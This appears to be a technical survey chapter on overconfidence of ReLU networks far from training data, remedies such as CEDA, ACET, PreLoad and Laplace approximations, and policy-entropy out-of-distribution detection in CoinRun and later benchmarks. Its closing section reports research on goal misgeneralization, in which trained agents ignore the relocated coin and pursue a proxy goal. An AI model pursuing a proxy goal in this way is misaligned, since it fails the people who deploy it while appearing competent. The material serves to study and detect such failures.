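As α grows without limit, this probability tends to 1.

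To see why, let vₖ be the row for class k in the final region. The logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. Let class m have the largest value of vₖ·x. Its lead over any other class j is

α(vₘ − vⱼ)·x + aₘ − aⱼ

The first term grows in proportion to α while the constants stay the same, so the top class's lead over every other class grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. "Almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the largest value, and these inputs have zero total volume. The biases, which determine the output when an input's signal fades, affect the probabilities less and less as the signal grows.

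Suppose a network has one input x and two classes, with logits 0.5·max(0, x) and 0, and all its training inputs lie between −3 and 3. At x = 2 the logits are 1 and 0, and the first class has a probability of 0.73. At x = 20 they are 10 and 0, and the probability is 0.99995, even though no training input was near 20. The condition rules out the case of negative x, where both logits are zero. The two rows are identical there, so the probability stays at 0.5 however far x moves. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce identical rows in a region unless the output there is constant anyway, and they leave open how a developer could enforce such rows.

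The theorem doesn't specify the distance at which high confidence sets in, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They scaled up images of random noise until a network assigned 99.9% confidence to one class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish this kind of argument, which is about the functions an architecture can represent, from a related result about the functions gradient descent finds. In that result, fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach a linear function along any direction from the origin. The proof by Hein and colleagues places no condition on how the weights were found, so a different training method cannot avoid its conclusion unless that method produces the identical rows.

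### Temperature scaling and rejection

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before softmax, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Dividing by a constant cannot stop the gap between the largest logit and the others from growing without limit. With T = 10, the network in the example reaches the same confidence ten times farther out. The larger T also reduces confidence on familiar inputs. The last row of the table shows a radial basis function network, whose logits shrink with distance.

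| Probability of the first class | x = 2 | x = 20 | x = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 0.73 | 0.99995 | almost 1 |
| ReLU network, T = 10 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Radial basis function network | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

A reject option, which declines to answer when the maximum probability is below a threshold, fails for the same reason. With a threshold of 0.9, the ReLU network in the example accepts every input above 4.4. Raising the threshold to 0.99 only moves that cutoff to 9.2.

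With two classes, temperature scaling does not change how inputs rank by confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trained networks to separate two CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on noise images scaled up 100 times. The AUROC was 0.11 both with and without temperature scaling. A value so far below 0.5 means the networks were usually more confident about the noise than about real photographs.

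The logits still carry some information. A logit of 10,000 is suspicious if none exceeded 20 in training, but softmax can turn both into a probability close to 1. A check that flags unusually large logits could therefore catch some of these inputs. This is an inference from the theorem, and common detectors instead treat large logits as a sign that the input is familiar. One example is the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number.

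### A network that does lose confidence with distance

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compute each logit from the distances between the input and the N training examples xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Each training example contributes to the logit of class k with a learned weight αₖₗ, and its contribution fades rapidly with distance. Far from every example all the logits approach zero, so softmax returns nearly equal probabilities. Theorem 3.2 states how far is enough. Let K be the number of classes, r the distance to the nearest training example, and A the largest value of Σₗ|αⱼₗ − αₖₗ| over all pairs of classes j and k. If

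r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K.

The RBF network in the table has a single centre at x = 2, with γ = 0.01 and A = 1. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives r ≥ 19.8, so beyond x = 21.8 both probabilities must lie between 0.49 and 0.51.

The limit is uniform because this network has no biases. If it had biases that matched the proportions of the training labels, it would provably revert to the optimal constant solution (OCS). Kang and colleagues could only observe this reversion as a tendency in deep networks.

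### How the theorem fits with the drift towards the average answer

The two results concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep an input vector's direction and increase its length without limit. Kang and colleagues assume in their main theoretical analysis that inputs have a length of at most 1, and their experiments mostly use images, whose pixel values are bounded. Blur and rotation mainly change the pattern in an image, not its length as a vector.

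The relation is exact in a ReLU network without biases, where multiplying the input by α multiplies every logit by α. In the earlier four-class example without biases, losing three-quarters of the signal lowered the top probability from 0.95 to 0.48. Multiplying that unfamiliar input by 10 changes its logits from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 0, 0) and raises the top probability to 0.9999. Both results can hold for one network because an unfamiliar pattern can reduce the top logit's lead per unit of input length, while greater length increases the total lead. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which reports both measurements on the same network.

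Networks can still be overconfident when their inputs are bounded. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, so they also tested scaled noise clipped to the valid pixel range. Ordinary networks still gave one class more than 95% probability on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images, depending on the training set. At a scale factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in uniform noise to full brightness. These images are strange, though a badly overexposed camera could produce something similar. The exceptions that Kang and colleagues found, adversarial digits and faces with impulse noise, also lay within a bounded range and enlarged the network's features, which has much the same effect as scaling the input.

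### Sensor readings without a fixed limit

The theorem does not require the input to be an image. A policy's inputs may include joint velocities, contact forces or distances in physical units, and a fault or a collision can produce values many times larger than any in training. If the policy is a ReLU network with softmax over its actions, a large enough observation should give one action nearly all the probability, and the entropy would be too low to trigger a check for high entropy. This is an inference, since Hein and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

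Changing one value, as a single faulty sensor does, is different from scaling the whole observation. But the argument about regions works for any straight line, including one that starts at an ordinary observation. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, moved noise images a distance of 10,000 in random directions. A threshold on maximum probability, set to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images, missed at least 99.7% of the noise images on all five datasets. A random direction changes every value, so this result does not show what one broken sensor would do. If the network's final region gives that sensor the same weight in every logit, including zero, the action distribution stops changing and may stay flat or confident.

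Policies with continuous actions can fail in another way. If a ReLU network outputs the mean of a bell curve over actions, that mean will usually keep rising or falling as the observation grows, so the commands become more and more extreme. If the network also outputs the logarithm of the variance, that value changes linearly too. Depending on the slope, the curve may widen towards infinity or narrow towards zero, so its width is not a reliable warning either.

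Clipping each reading to its training range limits how large the logits can get, because a continuous function on a bounded range has a maximum. The clipped noise images show that confidence can still be very high within that limit. Clipping also hides out-of-range readings from the policy. If the largest permitted force is 50 newtons, the policy receives 50 whether the sensor reported 51 or 5,000. It is therefore sensible to compare the raw readings with their training ranges before clipping them. This check does not need the network's uncertainty, but it would miss unfamiliar combinations of readings that are each within range.

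Normalisation helps only if it depends on the current input. Many developers standardise observations by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training spread. Both numbers are fixed, so this only adds an affine step and the theorem still applies. Batch normalisation also uses stored values after training, and Rashid and colleagues note that it does not prevent extreme confidence. They note that layer normalisation does, because it computes a new mean and spread for each input, which keeps the later layers bounded.

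A bounded lead can still be large. If the logits can differ by at most 10, a two-action policy can give one action a probability of 0.99995. Layer normalisation can also remove the information that a reading was extreme. Applied directly to the readings (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300), it returns about (−1.22, 0, 1.22) for both, so a policy that normalises its observations this way cannot distinguish them.

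### Training on noise

Since no adjustment to the probabilities can repair a ReLU classifier, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), mixes real images with noise and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly on the noise. The loss is

average of −ln p(y|x) over real images + λ · average of ln maxₖ p(k|z) over noise images z

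The second term penalises the largest probability the network gives to any class for a noise image, so it is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half are uniform noise. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds and restored the contrast, which gave the noise smoother patches. They set λ = 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise.

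With λ = 1, this loss also changes the OCS. Suppose a network gives the same output for every input, with M as its largest probability. Its average loss on real images is at least −ln M, and the noise term adds ln M, so the total cannot fall below zero. A uniform output reaches exactly zero, however the training labels are distributed. For the drone whose training actions were 70% "straight", the best constant output would become 0.25 for every action, so a complete reversion to it would show up as high entropy. This follows from the formula, but Hein and colleagues did not test it.

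CEDA can leave small regions of high confidence between the noise images it trains on. The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches for these regions. Starting from each noise image, it takes 40 steps towards higher confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then trains on the image with the highest confidence. For the final test, Hein and colleagues used a stronger search with 200 steps. The table gives the average maximum probability for each of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, where equal probabilities for all ten classes would give 0.10.

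| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Neither method harmed accuracy on CIFAR-10. The error rate was 8.9% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.4% with ACET. ACET worked almost perfectly on noise, even altered noise, but neither method made a real difference on photographs of classrooms or on CIFAR-100. An unfamiliar scene viewed by a robot's camera is more like those photographs than like noise, so the gains on noise may be weak evidence of how well the methods would work in deployment.

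The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, the share of images with more than 95% confidence fell to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to zero for CIFAR-100 and digits, but was still 50.2% for house numbers.

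### An extra class that grows faster

Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs and gives it the logit

z = w·G(x)² + b

where G(x) holds the features entering the last layer, the square applies to each feature separately, and every weight in w is positive. Ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features, whereas this one grows with their square. The squared term also means that the network's output is no longer piecewise affine, so Theorem 3.1 does not apply to it.

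Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of an ordinary class cannot approach 1 as an input is scaled up without limit. For ReLU features, they also prove that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable as almost any input is scaled up, under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues.

The guarantee holds only far enough from the training data. Suppose we add an extra class with the logit 0.01x² − 3 to the earlier example. At x = 200, the extra class has a logit of 397 and the first class has 100, so the extra class gets nearly all the probability. At x = 20, the logits are 1 and 10, and the first class still has a probability above 0.999. The extra class overtakes the first at about x = 55. Whether a real network also stays confident at intermediate distances depends on its learned weights. Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images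 so that it also responds to unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data.

The test of the guarantee used noise scaled up 10,000 times, with thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of familiar images. PreLoad missed none of the noise on any of the five datasets, while an ordinary network missed at least 99.4%. A network with the extra class but without the square missed between 0% and 80% on average, and its results varied widely between training runs. Outlier Exposure, which resembles CEDA but trains on real unrelated images instead of noise, missed all of the test noise on CIFAR-10.

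The square made little difference on realistic images. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 network missed an average of 51.1% with ordinary training, 6.0% with PreLoad, and 5.7% with the extra class but no square. The improvement on realistic images therefore seems to come from the 300,000 training images, and the square mainly adds protection at extreme distances.

### Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

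Kristiadi and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and treat the weights of its last layer as uncertain. They use a Laplace approximation, a bell curve centred on the trained weights whose width depends on how sharply the loss rises around them. Each input then produces a range of possible logits instead of a single value. For two classes, with m as the mean of the logit and v as its variance, the averaged probability of the first class is approximately σ(z), where

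z = m / √(1 + πv/8) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

When an input is scaled by a large α, m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α². The square root therefore grows as fast as m, and z levels off instead of rising without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence approaches a value below 1 that depends on the mean and uncertainty of the weights. The method does not change which of the two classes is more probable.

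If the weight of 0.5 in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.5, the confidence is 0.70 at x = 2 and 0.83 at both x = 20 and x = 200, so it is still higher for the distant inputs than for the familiar one. A standard deviation of 2 lowers the limit that confidence approaches at distant inputs to 0.60, but it also lowers the confidence at x = 2 to 0.59.

The experiments show the same trade-off. For two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on noise scaled up 100 times fell from 0.99 to 0.51 and the AUROC rose from 0.11 to 0.995, but confidence on familiar photographs also fell, from 0.96 to 0.76. The width of the prior controls this trade-off. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it partly by testing on noise images, which may have improved the method's results on noise.

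The proof covers only two classes. With ten classes and noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer method reached an AUROC of 1.00 for CIFAR-10 but 0.10 for handwritten digits, where its average confidence was 0.999. An approximation over all the layers, which takes more computation, scored 0.97 on digits. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) later made the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The square root in the formula then grows faster than m, so z falls to zero and the network becomes maximally uncertain far from the training data.

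Ensembles of ReLU networks can have the same problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under similar assumptions, the usual uncertainty measures for an ensemble also converge to fixed values far from the training data. There, each network assigns nearly all its probability to one class. If that class is the same for every network, both their disagreement and the entropy of their average prediction will be close to zero.

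### Repairs tested on robot policies

Researchers have since applied last-layer uncertainty to robot policies, with mixed results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measured disagreement between two copies of SmolVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, or robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction as input. The second copy was either trained separately or drawn from a last-layer Laplace approximation. Disagreement tracked the success rate across tasks much better when the copies were trained separately. The approximation was also slow, taking about five hours per trained model on one graphics card.

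One possible reason is how these policies produce movements. A flow-matching policy such as SmolVLA starts from random numbers and turns them into a sequence of movements over T small steps. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in BayesDiff, an earlier method for carrying last-layer uncertainty through such steps. BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step, so the differences they cause partly cancel. Each step adds a variance of order 1/T², so the total is of order 1/T, and the reported uncertainty shrinks towards zero as T grows.

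Their own method, CoMP, accounts for the same uncertain weights acting at every step, which makes their effects add up instead of cancelling. In a two-dimensional example with 100 steps, BayesDiff reported 1/46 of the correct variance, while CoMP came within 1% of it. On three sets of simulated manipulation tasks, CoMP was better calibrated than BayesDiff and matched or outperformed several other methods. CoMP corrects the shrinking, but it does not guarantee that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, because its proof assumes that the uncertainty added at each step stays below a fixed limit.

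Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) came closer to the RBF approach in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They left SmolVLA unchanged and added a separate component that compares the policy's internal features for the current observation with those for its training demonstrations. The similarity between two feature vectors z and z′ is exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The resulting uncertainty score is close to zero near a training observation and approaches 1 far from all of them, so it does not fall at large distances.

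In simulated household tasks, this score was about as good as disagreement between two policies at ranking tasks by failure rate and at choosing new demonstrations, and it was up to about 50 times faster to compute. These tests mainly measured how well the score identified tasks that the training had covered poorly, so Keller and colleagues also altered the camera images, instructions and robot state within tasks. Versions of the component that each read one kind of input could identify which kind was unfamiliar. Because the method measures distance between features rather than between observations, the score stays low if the policy gives a strange scene nearly the same features as a familiar one.

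## Using policy entropy to detect new levels in the game CoinRun

Results from image classifiers don't show how a reinforcement learning agent's action distribution behaves in unfamiliar situations. In 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues tested this by using the entropy of an agent's policy to detect video game levels it had not played in training. Their method, PEOC (policy entropy out-of-distribution classifier), worked moderately well when the agent had barely begun to train, and less well once it had mastered its training levels.

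### The hypothesis

PEOC computes the entropy H(π(s)) of the policy π in state s and flags the state if the entropy is above a threshold. Detection would be perfect if

H(π(s)) < H(π(s′))

held for every state s that the agent met in training and every state s′ that it did not. Sedlmeier and colleagues expect the two groups to overlap in practice.

The hypothesis is that training lowers entropy in the states the agent visits, while entropy stays higher in all other states. Whether it stays higher there depends on how the network generalises. The same weights produce the action distribution in every state, so an update that lowers entropy on a training level can also lower it on a level the agent has never seen.

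PEOC requires only a policy that outputs action probabilities, with no second network or examples of unfamiliar states. An earlier detector from the same group, based on epistemic uncertainty, works only for agents that predict the value of each action.

### The experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have not trained on. A program generates each level from a numeric seed, so researchers can make as many as they need. The character starts at the far left of the level, with a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character.

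Sedlmeier and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train 40 agents for 2.5 million steps each, every agent on a different set of four levels. They kept only the agents whose reward settled at the maximum, as a developer would before deployment, which left eight.

Each of the eight policies then played its own four levels for about 30,000 steps and newly generated levels for about 10,000. Every state from a new level counted as OOD. Two-thirds of the familiar states were used to fit three rival detectors. The remaining third and the OOD states formed a test set of about 20,000 states, half of them OOD.

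Policy entropy was compared with three other detection methods. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to distinguish real familiar states from artificial outliers. All three ran with default settings, so tuning might have improved them.

| Detector | Median AUROC over eight runs |
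|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Policy entropy after the last update | 0.63 |

The first-update policy scored between 0.71 and 0.78 in every run. The fully trained policy's scores ranged from 0.52, which is close to chance, to 0.76. Neighbouring frames of a game look nearly alike, so the evidence amounts to eight runs rather than 20,000 independent trials.

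### Why the trained policy gave the weaker signal

The policy that a developer would deploy was therefore the worse detector, and its median was below those of all three alternatives. Entropy on the training levels fell as the agents improved, which confirms the first part of the hypothesis. The drop in AUROC suggests that entropy on new levels also fell, enough to make the two groups overlap more.

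Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's early layers first learn general features of the game's images, which help distinguish new states from old ones. Further training concentrates the network on features that matter for collecting the coin, which may be less useful for detection. They propose examining this hypothesis later by visualising the features.

The early policy's high score is odd. After one update out of 150, or about 17,000 steps of play, the agent presumably still acts almost at random. Its entropy must be near the maximum everywhere, so the detector was ranking states by very small differences. Their size does not affect the AUROC, but a deployed check would need a finely set threshold.

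A developer could store the early policy and run it alongside the final one, only as a detector. That would require a second network, and the early policy's entropy would not measure the uncertainty of the policy that chooses the actions.

### A default that may be confident

Another possible explanation is that on unfamiliar levels the trained agent drifts towards the best policy that ignores the screen. In the original CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so that policy is probably to keep moving right, perhaps with regular jumps. An agent that reverted to it would look confident.

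Suppose the agent has 15 actions and its default output for unfamiliar states gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 14. The entropy is 0.59 nats, far below the maximum of ln 15 ≈ 2.71. A familiar state in which the agent is evenly split between jumping now and jumping a moment later has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A check for high entropy would therefore rank the familiar state as more suspicious than the unfamiliar one.

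This explanation is an inference that Sedlmeier and colleagues did not test. It fits the decline from 0.74 to 0.63, since an agent that has had one update has hardly begun to learn that moving right earns reward. But it can't be the full explanation, because a median of 0.63 means that a state from a new level still usually had higher entropy than one from a training level. Measuring entropy on new levels after each of the 150 updates would show whether it falls towards a confident default.

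In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give a more general reason to expect misplaced confidence. If an agent can fully observe its situation, it can earn the maximum reward on the training levels without ever randomising its actions. Training towards that maximum therefore doesn't teach the agent to randomise on other levels, even where it hasn't learned which actions work.

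They demonstrated this with an agent that guesses the labels of clothing pictures. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. An agent trained with Q-learning never changed its guess for a picture, so if its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated the mistake until the episode ended. A version that switched to random guesses after one error did better on new pictures, although both did equally well in training.

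An agent that accounted for its own uncertainty would spread its guesses across labels. Suppose it has no memory of earlier guesses, assigns probability p(y) to label y being correct, and guesses y with probability q(y). The expected number of guesses it needs is Σ p(y)/q(y), which is lowest when q(y) is proportional to √p(y). If two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best memoryless policy guesses them with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and needs 1.6 guesses on average. If one label has probability 1, the policy always guesses it. The entropy of such a policy would track epistemic uncertainty, as PEOC requires, but ordinary reward maximisation does not produce this kind of policy.

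### The effect of entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds k·H to the training objective, where k sets the size of the bonus. Its effect is easiest to see in a single decision. If action i earns rᵢ, the agent maximises

Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ + k·H(p)

and the solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/k). This is a softmax over rewards, so only the reward gap relative to k matters. The table shows the entropy of a choice between two actions, where the maximum is 0.69 nats.

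| Reward gap between the actions | Entropy at k = 0.01 | Entropy at k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When a policy is trained with an entropy bonus, its entropy in a familiar state mainly reflects how little the choice of action affects reward. An agent that has crossed the same flat stretch thousands of times may still have high entropy there because jumping doesn't reduce its reward. As with the trail-following drone, a larger bonus can make unfamiliar states harder to pick out.

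The bonus could also help a detector by keeping the agent from becoming almost certain of its actions everywhere. Neither effect helps the agent identify unfamiliar states. Ghosh and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy training and similar methods can do arbitrarily badly on new levels compared with the best possible policy, because the amount of randomness they add does not depend on what the agent has learned. In their maze example, the agent should act decisively in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in others, but a uniform bonus cannot teach it to distinguish the two.

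Ghosh and colleagues instead trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each for diverging from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. Where the four favour different actions, the combined policy spreads its probability across them. It beat PPO with an entropy bonus on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When both were trained on only 50 mazes, PPO got worse at new mazes during training and ended below its random starting policy. The experiments measured reward and not detection, so it is still unknown whether the combined policy's entropy would be a better way to detect new levels.

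Entropy bonuses improve play on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues used k = 0.01 as their standard setting in CoinRun and found that larger values helped agents complete more unseen levels. Adding randomness, through a larger bonus or by occasionally overriding the agent's action, helped more than any other remedy for overfitting they tried. No published comparison shows how PEOC's AUROC changes with k, so a developer may have to choose a bonus that improves the agent without knowing how it affects the detection of new levels. Reward training also tends to lower the entropy of language models, which raises a related concern.

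### New levels that the agent can play

Sedlmeier and colleagues counted every state from a new level as OOD, but a new level need not be difficult. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on 100 levels completed about 67% of new levels, compared with 99% of their training levels. With 4,000 training levels, their better network completed 96% of new ones. Stopping that agent on every new level would almost always interrupt a run that was going to succeed. Agents trained on only four levels, for a hundredth as many steps, probably generalise much less, but some new levels are very easy.

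The new and old levels in this test also came from the same generator, so they follow the same distribution, and the training levels were a very small sample of it. Many individual frames may be indistinguishable, since flat ground looks the same in any level.

Such frames limit any detector's maximum score. If half of the states from new levels looked exactly like training states, a detector that was perfect on the other half would have an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the early policy's 0.74 would be close to the maximum. The true share of such frames is unknown. In one of the eight runs, the autoencoder detected more than 40% of the OOD states with no false alarms, so at least that share of the run's new frames could be distinguished from training frames.

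Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, run a trained agent in changed versions of its environment and test detectors only on the versions where the agent fails. This tests the agent's competence more directly, but it makes the set of OOD cases depend on the agent. A more capable agent leaves fewer and probably harder cases, so scores for different agents are not comparable. Failure over a whole run is also weak evidence about any single state, since an agent can play well for 200 steps before its fatal jump.

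Sedlmeier and colleagues name the distinction a deployed system would need, between states seen in training, new states the policy can handle, and new states it can't. Entropy might in principle pick out only the last group, if it stayed low on new levels the agent can handle. In that case, some of the errors counted against the trained policy would be correct decisions. Testing this would require labelling each new level by whether the agent completes it.

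### False alarms when unfamiliar states are rare

Half of the states in the PEOC test were OOD, far more than most deployed systems would meet. Suppose that 1 state in 100 is OOD, and that a check detects 50% of OOD states and raises a false alarm on 20% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 states, 100 are OOD, and the check flags 50 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 familiar states, so 50 of its 2,030 alarms are correct, or about 2.5%. On a balanced test set, about 71% of its alarms would be correct.

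An AUROC in the low 0.70s implies roughly these rates if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, the fully trained policy's AUROC of 0.63 implies a detection rate of about 35% at a 20% false alarm rate, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

Cobbe and colleagues estimate that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A 20% false-alarm rate would mean 10 to 100 interruptions on every familiar level. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but the detector would also miss more of the new states. Judging each level as a whole may work better, since its states are either all new or all familiar. PEOC doesn't use this fact because it scores each state separately.

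### Later benchmarks

Researchers have since built several benchmarks for OOD detection in reinforcement learning. None of the three described here tests policy entropy as a detector, so they show how hard the problem is and how well other signals work, but not how PEOC would compare.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and playing the video game Pong. They changed physical quantities such as gravity in the first two tasks, in steps from a tenth to ten times the normal value for the cart, and corrupted the images in Pong. Their detectors measured the spread among several predictions, either from an ensemble or from one network with random parts switched off at each pass. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble averaged an AUROC of 0.88 over five trials. On the altered pendulums, the ensemble reached about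 0.60 at best, and the best method averaged 0.68. In Pong, the ensemble's best score fell from 0.91 to 0.84 with stronger blurring, so a more severe change was not always easier to detect.

Nasvytis and colleagues studied changes that unfold over time. They trained agents with random noise added to each observation or state. At a random moment in the test the noise stopped being independent from step to step, and each value began to depend on an earlier one:

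Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is fresh noise and φ sets how strongly the previous value carries over. In a variant, the noise depended on the value two steps back. The researchers kept the overall noise level constant, so only the pattern over time changed. A policy that sees one observation at a time is unlikely to detect such a change, and its entropy is unlikely to reflect it.

The strongest earlier detector, PEDM, predicts the next state with an ensemble and measures the error. It did little better than guessing, with average AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.59 across the three groups of tests. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, computes statistics such as peaks and autocorrelations over the last ten steps and scores how unusual they are. It had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 settings, though its AUROC sometimes fell below 0.60 on a simulated robot arm.

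They also added a rule for accumulating evidence. With Aₜ as the anomaly score at step t and Ā as its average on familiar data, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

and the alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. If the average score is 0.50 and a fault raises it to 0.55, no single step looks alarming, but the total grows by 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 1 after about 20 steps. In one test with the cart and pole, DEXTER with this rule needed 13 steps on average to raise the alarm, while PEDM with the same rule needed 133. The rule would work equally well with policy entropy as the score, and could exploit the fact that a new level stays new throughout, but this combination is untested.

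The ranking partly reversed on older tests with altered forces or body masses. PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on severe changes to the cart and pole, where DEXTER reached at most 0.71. DEXTER did better on most minor changes. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

Work in 2025 still focused on how the environment responds. *DEEDEE* (2025) aims to detect changed dynamics quickly and at scale. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) learns a model of normal state transitions and adds guarantees in the style of conformal prediction.

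The PEOC comparison did not match states by time, so part of its AUROC could reflect position in the level instead of novelty. This could happen if agents die early on new levels, because the OOD states would then come disproportionately from the beginnings of levels. In the 2026 moon-lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, some detectors' scores drifted during a normal flight. One detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, scored 0.90 when states after a fault were compared with states before it. Its score fell to 0.54 when faulty and normal flights were compared at the same time step, because it had mostly detected that the flight was further along.

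Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector can rank states well and still raise the alarm too late. PEDM, the best detector by average AUROC, took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it produced on held-out normal data. A detector based on statistics over a moving window ranked states almost as well, with an average AUROC of 0.84, and took 49 steps. When the lander's movements suddenly became larger than its engines should produce, PEDM scored 0.93 and took 297 steps, while the moving-window detector scored 0.90 and took 27. With thresholds set to catch 95% of faulty states, even the best detector wrongly flagged 38% of normal ones on average.

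All these figures come from one game and one trained agent. That agent was a Q-learning network, which doesn't output probabilities, so including PEOC in the benchmark would require a different kind of agent.

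## An agent that asks for help when its action distribution is uncertain

PEOC's original evaluation measured how well it separated familiar states from new ones. In deployment, such a check also triggers a fallback, which has to improve the system's behavior. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested an uncertainty check and a fallback together in CoinRun. Whenever the agent's action distribution looked uncertain, a second agent that had trained on the new levels chose the next action. Asking for help this way raised the agent's reward, but asking equally often at random moments raised it more.

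### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent outside its training distribution keeps its skills but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one that training rewarded. In a capability failure, the agent would instead die or get stuck on the way.

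On every training level, moving right and collecting the coin required the same actions and so earned the same reward. The network could therefore learn whichever goal was easier. Moving right doesn't require recognising a small object in a cluttered image.

The formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

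p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

p_agt is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some reward function R, averaged over many possible reward functions. p_dev is its probability under a policy d that need not pursue any goal, averaged over many such policies. The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or policy is beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. A quick run to the far wall is likely if the goal is to get as far right as possible and unlikely under an arbitrary policy, so it counts as goal misgeneralization when the test reward is low. Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small grid world, but for CoinRun they relied on the agents' behaviour.

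Agents behaved similarly in other games. Those trained in mazes with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In CoinRun, agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Developers can vary training levels this way only for changes they have thought of, so they would still need a check for the others.

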